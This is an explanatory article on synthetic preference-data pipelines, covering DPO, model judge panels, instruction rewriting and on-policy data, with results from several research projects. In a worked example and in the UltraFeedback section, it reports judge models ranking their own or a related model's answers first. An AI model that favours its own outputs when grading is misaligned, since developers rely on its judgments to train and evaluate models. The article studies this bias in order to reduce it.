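# Training data that language models write, rank and select: how multi-model pipelines work and where they fail

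## What a generate-and-rank pipeline is

A generate-and-rank pipeline makes training data for a language model from text that language models have written. Several models answer the same instruction, or one model answers it several times. Models then rank the answers by quality, and a developer trains a model either to imitate the best answer or to favor a good answer over a bad one. People write the grading criteria and often the first instructions, but in the most automated versions nobody reads the answers.

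The procedure is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the starting point with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had no post-training. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention Jeb Bush, John McCain and the rights of plant breeders.

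### How a model writes and how it learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, which controls how much two answers to the same instruction differ. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a developer can compute how likely a given model is to produce any text, including text it didn't write. Both training methods covered here use this probability.

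Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. The developer supplies an instruction and a response, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that each token of the response becomes more probable given everything before it. SFT can't teach the model that one answer is worse than another, because it treats every response in the data as an example to copy.

A preference pair adds that information. It consists of an instruction and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. The established way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback: fit a separate reward model that predicts which response people would prefer, then train the language model by trial and error to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss, the number that training pushes down:

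$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}
$$

Here x is the instruction, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. The model in training, the student, assigns probabilities π_θ, and a frozen reference model, usually the student as it was before this stage, assigns π_ref. The log-ratio Δ is the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the reference model's, with Δ_w for the chosen response and Δ_l for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant that the developer sets, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. Training aims to make Δ_w − Δ_l large, which means increasing the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected response's.

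The formula is derived from the older method's objective, which is to maximise reward while staying close to the reference model. At the optimum of that objective, the reward of a response equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the instruction. This term is the same for two responses to the same instruction, so it cancels if the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between their rewards, as in the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice. The calculation then requires only the student's and reference model's probabilities.

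At the start of training with direct preference optimization (DPO), the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on a pair is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. The difference is 10, which β scales to 1, and the loss drops to 0.31. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to 0.27, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the student still orders wrongly. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had *fallen* by 2 and that of the rejected one by 12, so DPO does not guarantee that the student will write the chosen response more often. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further.

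### One instruction, four generators, three judges

In an invented example, a rewriting model takes a question that a user once typed, "why is winter cold", and turns it into a fuller instruction: "Explain to a twelve-year-old, in under 120 words, why winter is colder than summer, and correct one common mistake about it."

Four generators, A to D, each write one response to the instruction, called a candidate. A and B correctly explain that the Earth's tilt spreads winter sunlight over more ground and shortens the days. A's explanation is rather dry, while B illustrates it with a torch held at a slant. C writes the smoothest prose of the four but wrongly claims that the tilt makes winter cold by moving that half of the planet further from the Sun. D answers correctly in three curt sentences.

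Language models called judges then score, compare or rank the candidates. A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts the developer combines into one. The panel here consists of A and B, which also wrote candidates, and E, which did not. Each judge ranks all four candidates, with 1 as the best, and the developer averages each candidate's ranks.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D |
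|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean rank | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 4.00 |

The selection rule takes the top candidate as chosen and the bottom one as rejected, so the pair is C over D. Training on this pair teaches the student to prefer a fluent answer with an error to a blunt, correct one. The ranking had two problems that need different fixes. Judges A and B each put their own candidate first, which looks like self-preference, although either might have ranked its own answer first on merit. The second problem is that no judge marked C down for its mistake. Removing A and B from the panel would fix the first problem but not the second, since E alone also ranks C first.

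Researchers have studied models that both generate and judge answers. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), four families of open-weight models answered 194 prompts, then each family judged all six pairings of the answers to each prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. A panel of judges is not necessarily better than one good judge. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2025) compared a single judge, a jury and a debate between models, and found that GPT-4o judging alone gave the most consistent results.

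Suppose now that the student is A, and that C is a smaller model from A's developer. People would say loosely that A learns from "its own" data, and the phrase could mean any of three things:

- A trains on text that A wrote. This would happen if candidate A had won.
- A trains on text that a related model wrote. This is what happens when C wins, and C may share A's habits and gaps because the two had similar training.
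- A trains on text that A helped to select but did not write. A win for the unrelated B would be a clean case: the words are new to A, but A's own taste had a third of the say in admitting them.

The cases can overlap. With C the winner, A is learning from a relative's text that A itself ranked second.

### From Self-Instruct to UltraFeedback

The method's parts appeared within about a year. In *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started with 175 human-written tasks. They showed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, eight tasks at a time and had it continue the list. They discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with earlier ones, then had GPT-3 write the answers. This produced 52,445 instructions for about $600. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written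 demonstrations, scored 40.8. One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% had no fault of any kind. The researchers filtered the data only with simple rules and did not compare answers with one another.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the company Anthropic, introduced comparison between answers the same month. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues first had a model criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned a model on the revisions. They then sampled two answers per request and asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which one better fitted a written principle. These verdicts replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. Researchers came to call the approach AI feedback.

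Both projects drew their answers from one line of models. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) made the case for using several. They ran 11 open models on 110,000 instructions and had ChatGPT compare all 55 pairs of answers to each of the 5,000 test instructions. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21.22% of the test instructions, and even the weakest model, Flan-T5, came first on 0.80%. A developer who uses only one generator therefore misses a better answer most of the time, but using several helps only if the developer has a way to recognise the better answer.

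For that task, Jiang and colleagues trained a small ranking model, PairRanker, which reads an instruction with two candidate answers and estimates which is better. They argued that answers from competent models differ too subtly for a ranker to score each one separately. A second model, GenFuser, merged the top three candidates into a new answer, because selection alone can't produce anything better than the best candidate. The combined system achieved an average rank of 3.2 among 12 competitors, against 3.90 for the best single model. It was built to give users better answers, and later pipelines used the same methods to make training data.

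PairRanker learned to favour candidates that resembled reference answers, and about 93% of those references came from ChatGPT or GPT-4, according to the dataset's breakdown. ChatGPT then evaluated the results, so "best" here largely means best by the standards of one developer's models.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) applied generate-and-rank at scale. For each of 63,967 instructions, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it sometimes graded its own responses. The resulting dataset has 340,025 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set in the paper's comparison. A reward model trained only on these scores agreed with human annotators on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four human-labelled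 collections, where guessing would give 50%. The scores therefore carry information about what people prefer, but they are still some way from replacing human judgments.

### Why developers do it

The practice is now routine. Lambert describes most popular datasets for DPO and its relatives as synthetic, including the one released with the open model Olmo 3. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) is a typical small project. The model being trained wrote all the candidates, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them, and 60,850 prompts yielded 12,204 preference pairs for the smaller of two models. The developers collected no human preferences because they lacked the resources. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same process for a Japanese model family. By contrast, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took preference labels from models by nine developers.

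Cost is the obvious reason to use models as judges. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and that one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. If the winter panel compared all six pairs of candidates in both orders, its three judges would make 36 calls, for less than 36 cents. Having one person judge each pair once would cost at least about $6. Simpler labels cost less from both humans and models, but the models are still cheaper. For a hate-speech task, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports costs of 8.3 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per GPT-5.2 label.

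Speed is another advantage, because a team that changes its criteria can relabel everything without recruiting anyone. Text from the student model also sometimes works better than text written by people. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared the two as sources of chosen responses for teaching a small model to refuse unsafe requests. The student assigned low probability to the refusals written by people, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. Training towards refusals that the student wrote under a suitable system instruction avoided both effects.

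However, human and synthetic preference data contain different kinds of error. Lambert calls the human data "high-noise and low-bias" and the synthetic data "low-noise and high-bias". Adding labels reduces the noise but not the bias, which a model learns more thoroughly from a larger dataset.

Errors can enter at every stage. A rewrite may change what the instruction asks for. Generators with similar training may all return versions of one answer, which leaves the judges little to choose between. Decoding at temperature zero removes the variety between repeated answers, and the most probable wording may not be correct. Judges may respond to a candidate's length or its place in the list, and they may favour text that they or a related model wrote. When judges share a misconception, the panel counts one error several times as agreement. A careless selection rule can produce pairs that differ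 more in style than in quality. A generator's traits may reach the student model through answers that every judge was right to approve. If the student then writes the next round's candidates, its errors re-enter the pipeline. Only a check from outside the models, such as a test with a known answer or a human reader, is sure to be independent of them.

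## Rewriting and expanding instructions

The pipeline starts from seed instructions, such as users' questions, handwritten tasks or instructions from an existing dataset. Many seeds are short, vague or similar to one another. A rewriting model turns them into clearer, harder or more varied instructions, and every later stage uses the new wording as the task. In the winter example, a four-word seed became a 21-word instruction with a specified audience, a length limit and a second task.

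### Evolving a seed

The best-known rewriting method, Evol-Instruct, comes from *WizardLM* (2023). It prompts a model to make an instruction "a bit harder" while keeping it reasonable. Five versions of the prompt deepen the instruction by adding a constraint, extending the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, demanding more steps of reasoning, or attaching input such as XML data. A sixth version asks for a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer topic. A rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, because the developers expected a model trained on a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to generalise worse. The winter rewrite adds 17 words, which is within the limit, but it adds several requirements at once, where Evol-Instruct would add one per round.

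The developers began with the 52,000 instructions of Alpaca, a Stanford dataset made by the Self-Instruct method. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT rewrote each instruction using one of the six requests, chosen at random, and then answered the new version. A rewrite failed if ChatGPT judged that it added no information, if the answer was short and contained "sorry", if the answer held only punctuation and filler words, or if the rewrite copied phrases from the request. Failed instructions went back into the pool unchanged for another try. The process yielded 250,000 instructions.

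None of these rules checks whether the rewritten instruction keeps the same task as the seed. This is acceptable in Evol-Instruct because each new instruction is paired with an answer to that instruction, so the two still match if the task changes. The omission becomes a problem when the developer wants an answer to the original question.

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 70,000 of the examples beat Vicuna, a model trained on the same number of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its win rate with human judges was 12.4 points higher on the developers' own test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's. But when Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, fine-tuned the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 143,000 Evol-Instruct examples, its length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 22.9% to 13.7%. The drop may be due more to the dataset's old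 answers than to its instructions, since the retrained model's responses were less than half as long as before.

Fixed rewriting rules also suit some subjects better than others. Asking for a faster algorithm makes a coding task harder but doesn't apply to a chat about winter. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore leaves the rules to the model. The model lists ways to complicate the instruction, plans a rewrite, carries it out and then reviews the result for unreasonable parts.

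### Starting from an empty user turn

*MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates instructions without seeds. Chat models are trained on conversations in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. Given only that marker, a chat model writes a user's question, because that is what usually comes next in its training data. One such question was "What materials should I use to build a nest?" Generation stops at the end-of-turn marker. Software then puts the question into the full chat format, and the model answers it.

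The Magpie team generated 4 million instructions with two Llama 3 chat models, 3 million with the 8-billion-parameter version and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version. On a server with four GPUs, the smaller model took about an hour and a half to write its questions and 50 hours to answer them. A thousand question-answer pairs cost 12 cents with the smaller model and $1.10 with the larger. More than half of the larger model's instructions are requests for information. A developer can use a system prompt to steer the questions towards a subject such as mathematics, but can't request a better version of a particular seed instruction, so Magpie expands a dataset but does not replace rewriting.

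Comparisons of instruction datasets can easily confuse the quality of the instructions with the quality of the answers. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on Magpie and on Evol-Instruct. The model averaged 24.2 on instruction-following benchmarks with Magpie and 20.4 with Evol-Instruct, but Llama 3 70B had written Magpie's answers and ChatGPT had written Evol-Instruct's. When GPT-4o-mini answered Magpie instructions instead, the average rose to 30.0, a bigger difference than the one between the two datasets.

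### Several rewriters, and the duplicates they leave

A developer who wants variety on one seed can have several models paraphrase it. Suppose that one model rewrites the winter seed three times and returns "Explain why winter is colder than summer", "Explain why it is colder in winter than in summer" and "Explain the reason winter is colder than summer". Three different models might return these:

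- "Explain to a child why winter is colder than summer."
- "My daughter thinks winter is cold because the Earth moves away from the Sun. Is she right?"
- "What causes the drop in temperature between July and January?"

The question about the daughter is the most useful because it puts candidate C's misconception in the instruction itself, so no generator can skip it.

Some evidence suggests that a single model tends to change different texts in similar ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini revise human essays and compared the drafts as embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The model's revisions moved the essays a long way in a common direction, even when it was asked for minimal edits. Human revisions moved them less, and in more varied directions. A pipeline that uses one model for rewriting therefore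 probably shifts all its seeds in a similar direction.

Whether adding rewriters improves the trained model is less clear. In *Ensemble-Instruct*, Lee, Sultan and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on examples from two 20-billion-parameter models and, separately, on examples from one 40-billion-parameter model. The small model scored 33.6 with the pair's examples and 34.4 with the larger model's. After a further step that kept only answers on which several models roughly agreed, the scores were 38.3 for the pair and 37.1 for the larger model. These gaps are small, and the models writing the examples differed in size as well as number. Changing the request can also add variety, and it needs only one rewriter. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used only GPT-4.1-mini but varied its instructions, such as asking it to reorder the clauses or adopt a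 casual tone.

More rewrites also mean more duplicates. Lee and colleagues kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. "Explain why winter is colder than summer" has seven words, and the ten-word version for a child contains all of them in order, so the pair scores 0.82 and the filter removes the second one. Checking every pair becomes slow, since 250,000 instructions make about 31 billion pairs. For their own dataset, Jiang and colleagues used MinHash, which condenses each instruction's short word sequences into a signature of 128 numbers and estimates the overlap from how many numbers match. Skipping this step lowered their model's average on instruction-following tests from 28.4 to 27.6.

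Text overlap misses the question about July and January, which shares almost no words with the others. Xu and colleagues instead measured the distance from each instruction's embedding to its nearest neighbour, which can catch a repeat that is worded differently. But embeddings can also make different instructions look like repeats. For example, "in under 120 words" and "in over 120 words" may have similar embeddings, although no answer satisfies both. Paraphrases of one seed are also close together by design, so a strict threshold would delete the paraphrases the developer has just generated. It makes more sense to apply the strict threshold between seeds and a looser one among the rewrites of each seed.

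### When the rewrite changes the task

The July question also wrongly assumes a reader in the northern hemisphere, while the seed would make equal sense in Australia. Rewrites can also drop a condition, such as the 120-word limit, or change the question to a related one, such as why Canada has colder winters than Spain.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Hallucination-R1*. They had several models paraphrase questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. They also scored how much the paraphrases varied, with higher scores meaning more variety.

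| Paraphrasing model | Paraphrases judged to change the meaning | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.0% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.6% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 0.40 |

The Qwen3 models rarely changed the meaning, largely because they returned near-copies. The two large models produced varied rewrites but changed the meaning in about 4% of them, which would be some 2,300 altered tasks in a dataset of 60,000 instructions. The questions being rewritten were short and factual, and an instruction with several conditions has more details that a rewriter could omit or change.

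The true rates may well be higher, because models are poor at noticing small changes amid large ones. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted a single change of meaning in scientific prose, such as how certain or how frequent something was. Four models judged the passage with only that edit, then with the surrounding text rewritten too and the altered sentence kept word for word. The rewriting raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. A short checklist of the commitments to compare lowered it by 24 to 76 points, and takes little effort to add to any rewriting stage.

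Human checks gave similar results. Faghih and colleagues filtered paraphrased questions with two models, one judging whether the paraphrase asked for the same information and the other testing whether each version followed from the other. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), annotators gave reworded judge prompts an average of only 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the lowest failure rate, but on a narrower test of whether the original answer still held. GPT-5 checked 2,400 perturbed benchmark questions and found five that failed.

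A two-way test suits paraphrases but would reject every evolved instruction, because the original doesn't imply the added constraint. The winter seed, for example, doesn't imply a word limit. A one-way rule works better for evolved instructions. The rewriting prompt in *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) requires that any program satisfying the new instruction also satisfy the original, and it allows at most one new constraint at a time. The winter rewrite passes because any good answer to it also explains why winter is cold, while the question about Canada and Spain fails.

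### Constraints that clash and constraints that do nothing

An instruction to correct three common mistakes about winter, illustrate each one and stay under 30 words is almost impossible to follow, although a response could meet any two of these demands. If a pipeline uses this instruction, every candidate response will probably fail at least one demand, and the ranking will show which failure the judges penalize least.

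*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that models comply less as requirements accumulate, partly because the requirements conflict. Its conflict scores cover only pairs of requirements, so they would miss the three-way clash above. Some developers prevent conflicts. For *MDP-GRPO* (2026), software added between one and six constraints from a list of 26 types and skipped any that contradicted an earlier choice, such as two incompatible rules about capital letters. This works for constraints that a program can verify but helps less with tone or content, where *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) still found unreasonable constraints and nonsensical queries among evolved instructions.

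Leaving conflicting or invalid instructions in the training data can make a model worse than it was before training. In Ren, He and colleagues' *SEIF* (2026), one model adds constraints to instructions and is rewarded whenever a second model fails to meet them. Impossible instructions would earn the most, so a filter gives no reward for those it finds conflicting or invalid. Training with the filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on CFBench, a test of following constraints, from 47 to 51. Training without the filter lowered the score to 45. The filter helped even though it agreed with human annotators on only about 80% of test cases.

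Other constraints are so easy that a model meets them without being given them. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) derived constraints from existing articles, then had GPT-4.1 Mini write a new article from the main task alone. The model met 20% to 30% of the constraints taken from a single article, and 50% to 60% of those that two similar articles had in common. A judge can't choose between candidates using a constraint they all meet by accident, so *UNSPECIFIC* had the model replace these constraints with harder ones.

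### Keeping the rewrite apart from the answer

Letting each generator rewrite the seed and then answer its own version is a mistake, because the ranking then mixes how good the rewrite was with how well the model answered it. Suppose D rewrites the seed to require one sentence, B rewrites it to require an analogy, and each does what its own version requires. Judges who see each response beside its own rewrite will find that both followed the instruction.

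Suppose a response's score is the sum of points for the model's rewrite of the instruction and points for its answering. Model A gets 2 for its rewrite and 5 for its answering, for a total of 7. Model B gets 4 for each, so it wins with 8, even though A would give the better answer to any instruction that both received. Adding judges can't fix this, because only one model answers each rewrite. To separate the two parts, all four models would have to answer all four rewrites, which makes 16 responses instead of four.

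The comparison would be unfair even if every rewrite kept the original meaning, because a generator can rank lower just for an unlucky phrasing. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models filtered paraphrases of benchmark questions, with no randomness in decoding. A model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the paraphrases on up to 23% of the questions in a benchmark. On school mathematics problems, the figure was 3% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for the small Llama-3 8B. The pattern held when the researchers required a second model to confirm that the meaning was the same.

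The design also undermines training with DPO, whose loss assumes that the chosen and rejected responses answer the same instruction.

Judging every response against the original instruction restores a common standard and penalises a model that strayed from the task. But the generators still answered different instructions. D's one-sentence response looks inadequate against the original, which set no length limit. If it wins anyway, the developer has to store it with an instruction that never asked for brevity, and a student trained on many such examples would learn to follow limits that its instructions don't contain.

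When all the generators answer one shared rewrite, the judges compare responses to the same prompt, as in the winter example, and the resulting pairs are valid for DPO. However, a bad rewrite spoils every candidate, and judges that never see the seed can't detect this. Using a separate model as the rewriter is also safer, because a generator's own phrasing might suit it better than it suits the others.

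Ranking the rewrites before any model answers them avoids most of these problems. Several models propose rewrites, and judges compare each with the seed to check that it keeps the task and can be satisfied. The best one becomes the shared instruction. Comparing four rewrites in pairs, in both orders, takes 12 calls per judge, and the texts are short. Given Kaliutau's results, the judges should use a checklist, and comparing the winning response with the seed at the end would catch some of the errors they miss. A developer who wants to keep several rewrites can treat each as a separate instruction with its own set of candidates. The case for this arrangement is based on reasoning about the comparison, and a direct test of the alternatives would be stronger evidence.

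### Choosing instructions by how models answer them

Judges who see only the rewrites can't know which ones will separate good answers from bad. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CROWDSELECT*, chose instructions after the answers were in. They used a public set of Magpie instructions that came with responses from 19 models and scores from three reward models. From the scores they computed three metrics for each instruction:

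- Difficulty is the average score with its sign reversed, so it is high when most models do badly.
- Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do well and others badly.
- Stability is the rank correlation between a model's size and its score within a developer's model family, averaged over five families. It is high when larger models do better.

If the winter candidates A to D scored 7, 8, 9 and 4, difficulty would be −7 and separability 3.5. If C is a smaller model from A's developer, that family's correlation is −1, because the smaller model scored higher. A low stability value would be a useful warning in this case, since C's answer is wrong, but it would also count against an instruction on which a small model gave the better answer.

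CrowdSelect puts the metrics on a common scale and adds them up, giving stability double weight. It then groups the instructions into ten clusters by embedding and draws equally from each, so that no topic dominates. Li and colleagues kept 1,000 instructions, each with its highest-scoring response, and fine-tuned four 3-billion-parameter models on them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained most. It scored 7.10 out of 10 on the MT-Bench benchmark, compared with 6.36 after training on 1,000 randomly chosen instructions. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, it scored 85.5, compared with 74.8 for the random selection. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 7.13 on MT-Bench after training on the selected data, no better than its 7.14 before fine-tuning, though training on the random selection lowered its score to 6.79.

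The Llama result is probably inflated, because the team compared different weights on the same two benchmarks and reported the best result. With equal weights, the model scored 6.91 and 81.8. The second score is barely above the 81.6 achieved by an older selection method based on tags.

Difficulty was the least convincing metric. When Li and colleagues trained the base Llama model on only the hardest instructions, it scored 76.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 78.6 when they used only the easiest. One likely reason is that a low average score can mean either a hard instruction or a broken one, such as a demand for three illustrated corrections in 30 words. Separability is less prone to this problem, because models tend to get similarly low scores on an impossible instruction. Training on high-separability instructions produced better results than training on low-separability ones on both benchmarks,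 but the 1.5-point difference on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

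## Generating candidate responses with several models

After settling on an instruction, the developer chooses which models will answer it. The developer can sample a single model many times and have a judge or reward model pick the best and worst answers, or collect one answer from each of several models, as in the winter example. Some developers pair a strong model with a much weaker one and label the strong model's answer as chosen without comparing the two answers. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets in a similar way, by whether the two responses share a source and by how the developer assigns the preference.

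Samples from one model resemble one another in style, so a judge has to separate them mostly by content. They also tend to share mistakes. Ten samples from model C could easily all contain some version of its error about the Earth's distance from the Sun. A pool of responses from several models is more likely to include a correct answer, but the responses also differ in length, tone and formatting, and the student may learn those differences instead. Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one removes the need for a judge, because the pipeline assumes the stronger model's response is better, but the preferred response then always has that model's habits.

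### Answers from the student and from other models

A response is on-policy if the student's current version wrote it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. If the student is A, only candidate A is on-policy, so both responses in the panel's pair, C over D, are off-policy.

The distinction matters for DPO because the loss compares probabilities that the student assigns. If A would almost never write anything like C's answer or D's, learning to tell them apart may barely change what A writes. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) warns that preference learning can stall here, and proposes a round of SFT beforehand to make the chosen responses likely. In *CroCo* (2026), the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from off-policy pairs written by a smaller model, aya-3B. With its own responses, it came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings.

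On-policy data is not always better, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three students on UltraFeedback's existing candidates and, separately, on candidates that each student wrote for the same prompts. One ranking model labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

| Student | Before training | After UltraFeedback's candidates | After its own candidates |
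|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Zephyr's result changed in a second round. After learning from UltraFeedback's candidates, the model gained 3.0 points from another round of them and 12.5 from a round of its own candidates. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment has two stages, and that students need diverse candidates in the early stage and good ones in the later stage.

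The comparison doesn't control for the quality of the candidates, and differences in quality are a simpler explanation that fits the table about as well. Even the best of Phi-2's own responses were probably poor, whereas Llama-3's were already competitive with much of what UltraFeedback's 2023 models had written.

A mixing experiment also suggests that on-policy data helps most when the rest of the data is good. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) added rejected responses from the student to two off-policy datasets. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. A 20% share did no better than 10%.

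### Olmo 3's two sources of pairs

In December 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, documented how it built the preference data for Olmo 3, its family of open models. The family includes a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

Further supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, made the Think version worse. The team instead used Qwen3 32B's responses in preference pairs. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. The team removed chosen responses that covered unwanted topics or in which the model identified itself as a different one, but left the rejected responses unfiltered because a bad one may make the contrast more useful.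 Having a judge choose from a pool of several models' responses was less practical because few open models have visible reasoning.

The Instruct version used the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off, and added pairs from a pool of models whose answers GPT-4.1 ranked. This part began as an update of the UltraFeedback-style pipeline behind OLMo 2, the previous generation. The team replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and brought in newer, more capable generators. The obvious expectation was a better dataset, but the student's average on nine benchmarks did not improve:

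| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the model after SFT) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer generators | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pool and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Scores on individual benchmarks changed more than the average did. Compared with training on OLMo 2's data, training on the updated pipeline's data raised the student's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.2 to 47.5. But it lowered the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, from 55.6 to 51.2, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 84.5 to 80.8.

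The Olmo team suspects that the new generators were all so good that their responses differed too little in quality. If the winter developer replaced C and D with models as capable as A and B, all four answers would be correct, but the judge would still have to choose one to reject. DPO would then lower the probability of a sound explanation because its wording was slightly less appealing. To restore a gap in quality, the team included responses from weaker models in every set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. Together, these changes added 2 points. The original update replaced the judge and the pool at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the disappointing result, but the recovery supports the team's explanation.

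Combining the judged pairs with the Qwen3 pairs gave the best average, 2.8 points above the Qwen3 pairs alone. About 70% of that margin comes from BBH, where the combination scored 66.9 and neither source alone scored above 54. On the other eight benchmarks, the combination beat the Qwen3 pairs alone by about 1 point on average. The two sources seem to complement each other, but mostly on BBH.

### Learning from the difference

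The unbalanced Qwen3 pairs are based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a student can improve by learning to prefer one response over a worse one, even if neither is better than what the student already writes. SFT on the same chosen responses would not help the student and might harm it. DPO can help because it trains on the difference, or delta, between the two responses, and the student may extend the improvement in the same direction.

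Geng and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy experiment that used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs brought the number down to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings but had no example of where to stop. Amplifying the difference between chosen and rejected responses is promising when that difference is correctness, but risky when it is anything else.

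They then tried real differences in quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones, and they trained the 8B model on these pairs. In the winter example, student A would learn to prefer its own answer over C's. The 8B model's average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7 and training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the model had written all the chosen responses itself.

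Geng and colleagues ran their practical test on Tülu 3, another open post-training project from the Allen Institute. Its preference data contains answers from models with up to about 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student but used responses from Qwen 2.5 3B as the chosen answers and responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs raised the student's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

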